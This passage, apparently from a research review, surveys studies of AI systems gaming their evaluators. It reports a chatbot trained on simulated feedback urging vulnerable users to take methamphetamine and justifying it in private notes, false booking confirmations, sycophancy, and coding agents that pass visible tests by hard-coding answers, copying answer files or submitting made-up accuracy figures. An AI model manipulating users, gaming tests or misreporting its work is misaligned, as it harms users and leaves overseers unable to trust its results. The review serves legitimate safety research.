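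The experiments also provide no evidence of schemes that develop over a long conversation, such as upsetting a user first to win their trust later. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over as many as ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than with one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

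Williams and colleagues did not run the experiment with real people because it would have been costly and possibly unethical. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This pattern may mean that such training has similar effects with real users, but it could also arise if companion apps attract more vulnerable people. Eshuijs and colleagues say it is an open question whether their own results would carry over to real human feedback.

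### Reasons in the model's private notes

A policy that treats gullible people differently might be predicting how they will react, or it might have learned a habit that certain words trigger. To investigate, Williams and colleagues took a model trained in the therapy setting, where 10% of users were gameable, and asked it to write private notes before each reply, which it had not done during training.

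The researchers gave the chatbot two descriptions of a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of falling asleep at work. When the description said he depended on the chatbot's guidance, the chatbot wrote in its notes that he needed the drug to keep his job, and it urged him to take it. When the description said he was willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, the chatbot's notes listed the dangers of a relapse, and it suggested exercise or meditation.

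The notes almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. The researchers then tried to rule out this justification by describing a man who had never taken methamphetamine and saying that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. The model recommended the drug in 19 of 20 replies. In one set of notes it concluded that the doctors were wrong, and in another it misread the description and concluded that he would die without the drug. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do.

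Some notes look more like deliberate manipulation. In one, the model gave the user's dependence on the chatbot as a reason to try to persuade him. In the booking setting, the model wrote in one set of notes, "Mentioning the error is not helpful." But the user's dependence was already in the prompt, and the researchers had instructed the model to keep asking itself why it had each goal until it reached the "root" of its motivation. Such questioning can lead a model to state a sinister motive that it had not acted on.

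Training had rewarded only the replies, so the simplest explanation is that it made the model likely to give encouragement, and the model came up with reasons for it in its notes. If so, a kind justification in the notes shouldn't reassure us much about the reply, and a scheming one is only weak evidence that the model had a plan.

### Competing for customers, voters and followers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a more ordinary kind of approval. El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each real product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different life stories chose between them. Training made the model more likely to produce the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated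 people's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and did not instruct the simulated people to prefer falsehoods.

The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales and election comparisons are misleading because each combines the gain from one training run with the harm from another. The table takes each gain and its harm from the same run, using the runs with text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's share exceeded 50% against its starting model, in percentage points.

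| Task and model | Gain with the audience | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

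False claims became more common in five of the six cases, but they remained uncommon. Llama produced about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand. The 188.6% increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate nearly tripled from a low starting point. Llama's posts became more accurate.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

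El and Zou tested some of the output on real people. Participants who compared pairs of product descriptions preferred the one from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is close to its gain with simulated customers. Training against simulated people can therefore produce writing that real people prefer. But false claims can't explain much of this success. If 2.6% of the pitches were misleading and all of them won, while the rest won half the time, the model would have won only 51.3% of comparisons.

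The participants judged the finished model but did not train it. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, so training on their choices might produce fewer falsehoods.

The false claims were simple. In one example, a pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, a post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80 when the article said at least 78. The silicone claim might be a deception that customers rewarded, or just a guess, since many such cases are made of silicone. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) treats hallucination and deception as separate sources of fabrication. Selection can strengthen either if customers prefer a specific detail to a vague one.

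### How deep these exploits are

The therapy policy is the clearest case so far of an exploit tailored to the person. It encouraged or discouraged the same act depending on facts about the user's character, whereas a model that agrees with everyone responds only to the opinion each user expresses. The tailoring was still crude, because the policy sorted people into just two groups and the researchers had created both.

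Some exploits were better hidden than others. A false booking confirmation looks exactly like a real one, and the user can't see the failed attempt behind it. Praise for heroin is obvious to any outsider, but a developer who relied on standard tests could miss it if the model offered it to only a few people. No exploit in the earlier cases was hidden in this way. The targeting came from the rewards, which favoured proper advice for everyone else, rather than from anything the policy did to hide the exploit.

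Most of the exploits had one or two parts. The therapy policy recognised a cue and encouraged the user. The advice policy's exploit was slightly deeper, because it got the user to act in one turn and benefited from their good mood in the next. However, the researchers had programmed the good mood.

A traveller who is falsely told that a booking succeeded will find out on reaching the hotel. Steering travellers away from booking is much less likely to be discovered, and it got past a filter that had access to the booking error and a definition of the deception. But the filter was a small model from 2024, and nobody has tested whether careful people would notice the steering.

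Williams and colleagues used ratings from language models, so their findings don't show how large any of the effects would be on people. The 56.2% that El and Zou measured with real customers is a modest advantage, and some of it may come from honest improvement in the writing.

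## Comparison with deliberate persuasion and manipulation

Real customers preferred El and Zou's trained sales pitches 56% of the time. To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how well people do when they set out to persuade, which several recent experiments measure. A skilled debater differs from ordinary approval training in both the goal and how the methods arose. Experiments in which people set the goal but the methods arose through blind selection are therefore especially useful, because they change only the goal.

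### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a model. The researchers measured each effect relative to a chat with a model about a non-political topic.

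| Human persuaders | Shift towards the persuader's side | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the models.

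The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, using a tool that showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what a model would have written at any point. The debaters put more facts into their next conversations, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

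Under these limits, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and machine, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The limits also changed speed and length, so they don't isolate the effect of claims, but persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

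Confident wording didn't explain the models' lead either. The models used fewer emphatic words than the humans, though also fewer hedges. A confident tone can hide a mistake from raters, but changing someone's mind about a policy is a different task.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

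Most of these effects faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

The human experts were a strong baseline for persuasion by text, but not for fraud. They argued with strangers about public policy or asked for a small donation. An experienced swindler might have been better at getting people to act against their own interests.

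### Training a model to change minds

The instruction to argue with facts came from an earlier and larger study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, shifted opinions by 8.34 points. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.60 points. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than the basic instruction.

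The researchers also tried to improve persuasion through training. Teaching open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no reliable effect. The more successful method used a reward model fitted to 56,283 conversations, which learned to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion without being given a description of what makes a reply persuasive. At each turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-N selection for opinion change instead of approval.

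Selection made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive. One small model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were more alike and left less to choose from. Critics of the argument for deep exploits would expect this.

The methods can be compared unusually directly because they had the same goal and were measured in the same unit. Blind selection from a dozen drafts added 2.32 points in the open models, about as much as the 2.29 points from the most successful strategy people had devised, which came from research on persuasion. However, the two averages cover different sets of models. The two gains can also add up, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions.

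### Dense claims, some of them false

The factors that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations, after testing its verdicts against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models' claims by 2.22 percentage points.

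The researchers also estimated that models combining all the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. A listener would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The persuasion doesn't seem to come from the falsehoods themselves. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. They also found that participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

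False claims therefore seem to bring no advantage over true ones, but they also carry no penalty, so training for persuasion doesn't discourage them. A model that has to supply dozens of facts may run out of true ones, so it can start making false claims without developing a separate habit of lying.

But persuasion training probably does more than teach models to pack in more claims. Reward-model selection added just 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. In the 2025 data, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, so the added claims would account for around 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Claims may count for more when there are few of them, but much of the gain probably came from another change that selection produced and the researchers didn't identify. Across all the randomised conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in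 persuasiveness. The finding about dense claims is better supported for instructions than for training, and researchers looking for subtler techniques should examine what selection changed when the number of claims stayed the same.

### Models told to manipulate

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how much manipulation adds to arguing for one side. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards the riskier of two funds, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. These included appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. Others talked to a version with the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive them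 or invent misinformation. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments.

The table covers people who initially leaned against the side that the model or the cards favoured, and gives the percentage who ended up on that side.

| Topic | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

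The instruction to manipulate made a clear difference only for supplements, where the model without that instruction did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety restrictions on health topics made its conversation dull and repetitive. People rated the manipulative version more knowledgeable and helpful on this topic, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect a better conversation. Among people who already leaned towards the favoured investment, the manipulative version also strengthened that preference more often (49% compared with 42%).

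In the policy conversations, the researchers used another language model to detect the manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies and 8.8% of the other version's. The manipulative version changed hardly any more minds, even though its replies contained such tactics more than three times as often. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in people's views, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the detector was unreliable on borderline cases, where it agreed with human judges just 57% of the time.

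The model had a persuasive goal in both versions, but the researchers also ran simulated conversations in which it was only supposed to help someone decide. It then used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Having a side to argue for was apparently enough to cause some manipulation. Since no people took part in these conversations, they don't show what effect the tactics would have on people.

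The model in Sharma and colleagues' misconceptions test was also instructed to write false answers. In one part, the researchers drew 4,096 of these answers per misconception and used Claude 2's reward model, which predicts human approval, to choose the best. For the hardest misconceptions, it chose an answer that left the mistake uncorrected about 75% of the time. A selector that always favoured the truth would have done so only about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, at least one answer corrected the mistake despite the instructions, but the reward model did not choose it. The crowdworkers were harder to fool and mostly preferred a correction with an explanation.

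### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

This kind of influence doesn't require language. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built programs that steered people's choices in simple computer tasks. They modelled how people learn and choose using recurrent neural networks, which process events in sequence, and then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that could push those choices towards a target.

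The method worked on people in all three tasks tested, which involved choosing between actions, holding back a response and making decisions in a social setting. The first was a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly picks an option and sees whether it earns a reward. The game fetched its reward information from a server before each choice, so the adversary could respond to the player's earlier choices.

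The procedure is much like training against a reward model, except that Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their model to the choices people made instead of the ratings people gave. The researchers set the goal deliberately, but the adversary learned its tactics by trial and error. A program trained this way can exploit a regularity in human behaviour that nobody has described, as long as the model of people has captured it. The result is therefore direct evidence that trial-and-error training can find weaknesses in people, not just in models of them.

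It is weaker evidence about chatbots because the adversary controlled the events in a small game and could influence many quick choices in a row. A model answering a question has far more possible replies to choose from and usually gets one rating for each, so the search is harder and the feedback is less informative.

Similar methods work on language models that act as judges. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* trained one model to write introductory text that led a second model to produce higher-scoring answers. The improvement carried over to judges not used in training, and the method was almost impossible to detect because it never edited the answers. Despite the title, the judges were all models, so this is not evidence about people.

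### Blind and deliberate means side by side

The following table sorts the main cases by what people intended and how the method of influence arose.

| Case | Intended influence | Origin of the method | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts in Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Persuasion | Planning and practice | Opinions moved 7–10 points |
| Models in the same experiments | Persuasion | Instructions to use facts | Opinions moved about 13 points |
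| Reward-model selection in Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Persuasion | Blind selection | Opinions moved 2.3 points further in open models |
| Manipulative Gemini in Akbulut and colleagues | Manipulation | Instructions | Few extra changes of mind, except on supplements |
| False answers in Sharma and colleagues | Deception | Instructions and blind selection | People mostly preferred explained corrections |
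| Game adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues | Steering choices | Trial and error against a model of people | Choices shifted in three tasks |
| Approval-trained models in Wen and colleagues | None | Blind selection | People accepted 18–24 points more of the wrong answers |

The effects in the last column have no common unit. A 13-point shift in opinion is an average movement along a scale with no correct answer. The increase in Wen and colleagues' experiment is in the share of wrong answers that people accepted while trying to catch mistakes. Someone can be steered towards a button in a game without believing anything new. The fact that 24 is more than 13 therefore doesn't show that approval training beat the debaters. Flattery is also hard to compare with the debaters, because it has large effects on approval and on people's view of their own conduct, neither of which the debaters tried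 to change.

Some other measures of depth, such as tailoring, are easier to compare. Deliberate persuasion needed surprisingly little tailoring. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about the listener, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, although it also gave the model more time and space to present claims. The therapy chatbot trained on simulated users tailored its advice more closely than the models in these experiments did. The game adversary is the best example of tailoring by blind means that researchers have tested on real people.

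Concealment looks similar in deliberate persuasion and approval training. Participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments could barely tell a mostly truthful partner from a less truthful one, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators often missed errors. The evaluators' failure is stronger evidence of concealment because their task was to catch mistakes, while the participants had no such task.

Deliberate persuasion falls furthest short of its reputation in the number of coordinated parts it uses. Even thirty-seven claims don't have to fit together like the parts of a confidence trick. Each can add a little support, or the listener may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task were, if anything, more intricate, because they combined invented evidence with a consistent argument.

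Researchers have mostly not tested whether deliberate persuasion survives careful checking. Akbulut and colleagues kept participants from leaving the browser window, and Sharma and colleagues restricted crowdworkers' access to the internet. A fact-checker could presumably find most of the false claims in the political conversations, as the researchers' own system did. The effect faded over several months, but this doesn't show that people saw through bad arguments, because they could also have forgotten good ones.

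### How much a deliberate goal adds

If supplying many facts is the most effective way to persuade someone by text, blind selection should find it easily. Each added claim makes the text more persuasive, so training can reward every small increase, and the difficulties with a five-part deception don't arise. Approval training already tends to produce long, detailed answers. Length is a shallow exploit, but models lost their advantage over elite debaters when they were held to human length and speed, so a simple method can evidently be as effective as a skilled persuader's.

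Two versions of GPT-4o give a rough idea of how much a developer's ordinary training can change persuasiveness and accuracy. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the version from 27 March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 percentage points lower. Both changes are larger than those that reward-model selection for persuasion produced in the open models. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed in training, so the result is consistent with approval training making models more persuasive as a side effect, but also with many other explanations.

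The gap may be larger outside these experiments. A fraudster may spend weeks winning someone's trust, whereas the median policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that people may respond differently to someone they know. Ethical limits also kept the stakes low. Planning might matter much more when the target has to send their savings, keep a secret or ignore a worried relative. Approval training that scores single replies would have difficulty finding schemes that need such planning.

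A model's goal also determines the direction of its influence, even when the methods are alike. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model whose task was to persuade them. A model trained on users' approval has no such task, and if someone already holds a mistaken opinion, agreeing with it is usually easier than changing it and may earn a better rating.

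## Whether more capable models find more sophisticated exploits

The models trained in the main experiments on misleading evaluators and exploiting simulated users were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for the openly available DeepSeek-V3. If more capable models find deeper exploits, as Yudkowsky would expect, these experiments understate the problem. But if more capable models rely less on exploits, part of the problem will shrink as models improve.

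"More sophisticated" can mean three things, and people often cite evidence for one as if it settled the others. More capable models might exploit their evaluators more often. Their exploits might be more elaborate, with more coordinated parts or closer tailoring. Or their exploits might work better on people, so that evaluators accept more wrong answers. A model that opens every reply with a compliment exploits its evaluators constantly but simply, and an intricate attack on an automatic test may have no effect on a person.

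### What greater ability changes

A more capable model produces a wider range of responses for training to select from. In the earlier example of a deception with five parts, each part appeared in 10% of the starting model's responses and all five appeared together in one in 100,000. If a model that writes better produces each part 30% of the time, all five appear together in about 24 of every 10,000 responses, and training can reinforce the full deception directly.

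A more capable model may also predict more accurately what an evaluator will check, and even if it doesn't, its work is harder to check. A person can find the mistake in a ten-line program by reading it, but not in a program of ten thousand lines.

On the other side, honest success becomes cheaper. A model that can solve the problem has less to gain from disguising a failure. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $c$ the share of right answers that evaluators accept, and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of all answers that evaluators accept is then

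$$A = a\,c + (1-a)\,f$$

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one of the rewards raised the false positive rate from 41% to 65%. This 24-point increase applies only to wrong answers, so it adds 12 points of approval for a model that is right half the time and 2.4 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

This does reduce the incentive, but it is less safe than it looks, because the gain on each wrong answer is still 24 points. Wrong answers come up one fifth as often in training, which slows the learning of the exploit but doesn't reverse it. A persuasive style may also raise $c$, since evaluators sometimes reject right answers, and that part of the incentive doesn't shrink as accuracy improves.

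The order of learning also matters, because a policy that learns persuasion early gains less approval from becoming accurate. Suppose evaluators accept 90% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones. Each extra percentage point of accuracy then adds 0.49 points of approval. If persuasion raises the share of wrong answers they accept to 65%, each point of accuracy adds only 0.25, about half as much.

The larger difficulty is that developers give a better model harder problems, which it gets right only half the time, and the 12 points return. Greater capability lowers the incentive when the tasks stay the same, so the effect in practice depends on how quickly they get harder.

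### Sudden changes in small simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of the link between capability and exploitation, using tasks that didn't involve language. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained policies to control traffic, respond to a simulated epidemic, give insulin to a simulated patient and play the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks and kept a separate measure of what they really wanted. They then varied the size of the policies by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

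In five of the nine cases, larger policies did worse by the true measure. In four of those five, performance dropped suddenly once policies reached a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

The clearest example involves cars joining a highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller policies let their car merge, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger ones kept the car stopped on the ramp. With invented numbers, if merging slows all 20 cars to 27 metres per second, the average is 27, but if one car stays stopped and the other 19 travel at 30, the average is 28.5. Stopping the car therefore earns a higher reward, even though its journey never ends.

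This is evidence that a small model's good behaviour doesn't always predict a larger model's. Parking a car is a single act and simpler than merging, so the result isn't evidence of elaborate exploits.

Making the policy larger did not always do harm, either. In one version of *Riverraid*, the flawed reward favoured staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true measure was the ordinary game score. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned more points. Some policies, however, exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

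A policy can also be made more capable by training it longer or giving it more precise control. In another version of the game, the flawed reward put too little weight on smooth movement. Larger size did no harm there, but longer training did. Training improved both the flawed reward and the true one at first, then eventually lowered the true one. In the traffic simulation, letting the policy control its car more precisely left the flawed reward roughly constant and lowered the true one.

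The policies were specialized, the researchers had built the flaws into the rewards, and no person judged the results. The sudden drops still matter because both critics and defenders are tempted to extrapolate from small models. Eshuijs and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter chatbot changed in a similar way during training, abruptly starting to exploit simulated users halfway through.

### Sycophancy and size

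Sycophancy has been measured across model sizes for longer than any other exploit. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues recount, Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022, using tests written partly by language models, that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Perez's team also reported that the amount of reinforcement learning made little difference, and that even models with none were sycophantic. The team thought this might reflect online discussions between people who already agree.

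An independent rerun of one of the tests soon cast doubt on the claim about models with no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's base models, which had learned only to continue text, agreed with the user about 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and the larger ones were no more sycophantic. Two of OpenAI's further-trained models did agree with users too much. The original and rerun results come from different companies' models, and may differ because of the training data, the wording of the prompts or something else that neither side identified. Together they rule out a simple law that larger models are more sycophantic.

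Newer results mostly suggest the opposite. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models were less likely to abandon a correct answer to match a user's opinion. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, after which the trend levelled off. Larger models also tended to be more confident, even when they abandoned a correct answer. If people trust confident replies, each of these rarer mistakes may do more damage.

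*SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt changed models' answers. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to these cues, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion, so size alone explained little of the variation.

Results conflict for models that process images as well as text. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) had small models score pictures of fantasy characters and found that sycophancy fell steeply with size (a correlation of −0.96). The reported significance levels suggest a sample of only about six models, so one unusual model could change the result. *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) found that total sycophancy rose with size in most of its models. Part of that rise may be confusion, because some models contradicted themselves when a question contained a trap, and the researchers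 couldn't tell whether those models had noticed the trap.

Some of the disagreement may come from the questions used. One item in the 2022 tests asked whether most recent research in a certain field was on the wrong track. That question has no agreed answer, so knowing more gives a model little reason to disagree with the user. When a question has a correct answer, a more capable model is more likely to know it and can more easily reply honestly. If this explanation is right, greater capability will reduce flattery about arithmetic much sooner than flattery about a user's conduct in a quarrel, where visitors to Chatbot Arena seemed to want agreement most.

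### Coding agents that pass the visible tests

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 seem to support opposite answers for modern models. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 systems from scratch, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features as often as they liked. A hidden set of tests then combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding any requirements. The researchers measured exploitation as the gap between the pass rates on the two sets of tests.

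Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests. More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller. Even the strongest model still had a gap.

But the gap measures any failure that the visible tests miss, including honest failure. In one database project, the agent wrote separate code for each kind of query. The code passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces didn't share the information needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues say this wasn't deliberate gaming, and they found deliberate exploits were rare. A weak programmer who tries hard will also write code that works only in simple cases. The trend is therefore evidence that capable models do better work, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they are less inclined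 to cheat.

The trend is also uneven. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three methods the researchers used to search for better programs.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, but the worst gap was 21 points for systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Developers give longer projects to better agents, so better agents could have a smaller gap at any given length but a larger gap in the work they actually do.

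More feedback didn't reliably help. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but raised the gap for a C compiler by 25 points. Giving the agents more rounds to improve their programs didn't remove the gap and often made the worst cases worse. Richer tests seem to help when an agent can do the work and lacks only an incentive, which is also when honest success takes little effort.

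### The effect of reinforcement learning

The other benchmark, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), counted rule-breaking directly. It gave 13 models tasks such as searching logs, cleaning data and speeding up programs. The files the models could access included shortcuts, such as a list of precomputed answers. A logging system recorded every command, and fixed rules identified exploits. In an audit of 100 runs, a human reader disagreed with these rules only three times.

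The widely cited result compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. V3's later training relied mostly on imitating examples, whereas R1-Zero learned by reinforcement directly from the base model. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. That difference is too large to be chance, but reinforcement learning may not explain all of it, because the models' entire later training differed. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

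The rest of the results are a better test of whether capability itself matters. The table shows six of the models. The hard versions of the tasks had the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
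| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, yet one never used an exploit on the standard versions and the other did so about once in eight or nine cases. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation is about 0.26, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The success rate is an imperfect measure of honest ability, because a model that copied the right answer from a forbidden file still counted as successful. Even so, a model's training seems to matter much more here than its ability.

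The hard tasks support the reasoning in the worked example. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard tasks, and the exploit rate rose for every model. The two Claude models' increases were too small to establish individually, but the pattern across all 13 models was clear. The shortcuts were no easier than on the standard tasks, so the extra work of an honest solution was enough to raise the exploit rate.

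Exploits also became more common when Thaman linked tasks into chains. The rate rose sharply at the fifth step, the first one whose result an agent couldn't check. An exploit that guarantees a pass is more useful when the agent can't tell whether its honest answer would pass.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to infer a general effect of scale from comparisons like these. Models that differ in size also differ in training, architecture and prompting, and each benchmark offers its own opportunities to cheat. They say that trends in sycophancy also depend on the setting. This caution looks right given Thaman's table, where comparing only V3 with o3 would suggest that better models cheat more, and comparing only R1-Zero with Opus 4.5 would suggest the reverse.

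### Whether the exploits become more elaborate

None of this establishes that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits. Most of the examples are simple. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, it listed the folder, found a file of precomputed answers and copied them out in two calls. R1-Zero's exploit was slightly more involved. Its task was to train a predictive model, and it read the script that would check its work, which tested only whether the right files and numbers were present. It then submitted made-up accuracy figures and an empty file in place of the model.

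The most striking exploit in SpecBench was large but simple. An agent that was supposed to write a C compiler instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The agent had already written an honest compiler of 7,900 lines in the same run, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected blindly from this capable model's output, keeping whichever program scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the honest compiler. A more capable agent might have written an honest compiler that passed 98% of the visible tests, and the same procedure would then have kept it.

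In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models readily applied known exploits but rarely invented new ones. This fits the critics' view that the starting model limits the search for exploits.

Exploits can become more serious without becoming more elaborate. Carson Denison and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, using a curriculum that began with flattery and led up to reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the process that calculates its own reward. Zhao and colleagues summarise the finding as an escalation from simple to severe forms of gaming. The experiment varied the model's history of rewards, not its capability, although it is sometimes cited as evidence about capability. It suggests that a model rewarded for simple tricks may also game its rewards when the stakes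 are higher.

Tampering also isn't necessarily deep on the five measures. Changing a stored score may take one command, and anyone who compares the file with a backup will see the change. But if a developer trains away flattery only where it is easy to notice, the escalation is a reason to worry about what the model learns from the remaining flattery.

### A formal argument about growing complexity

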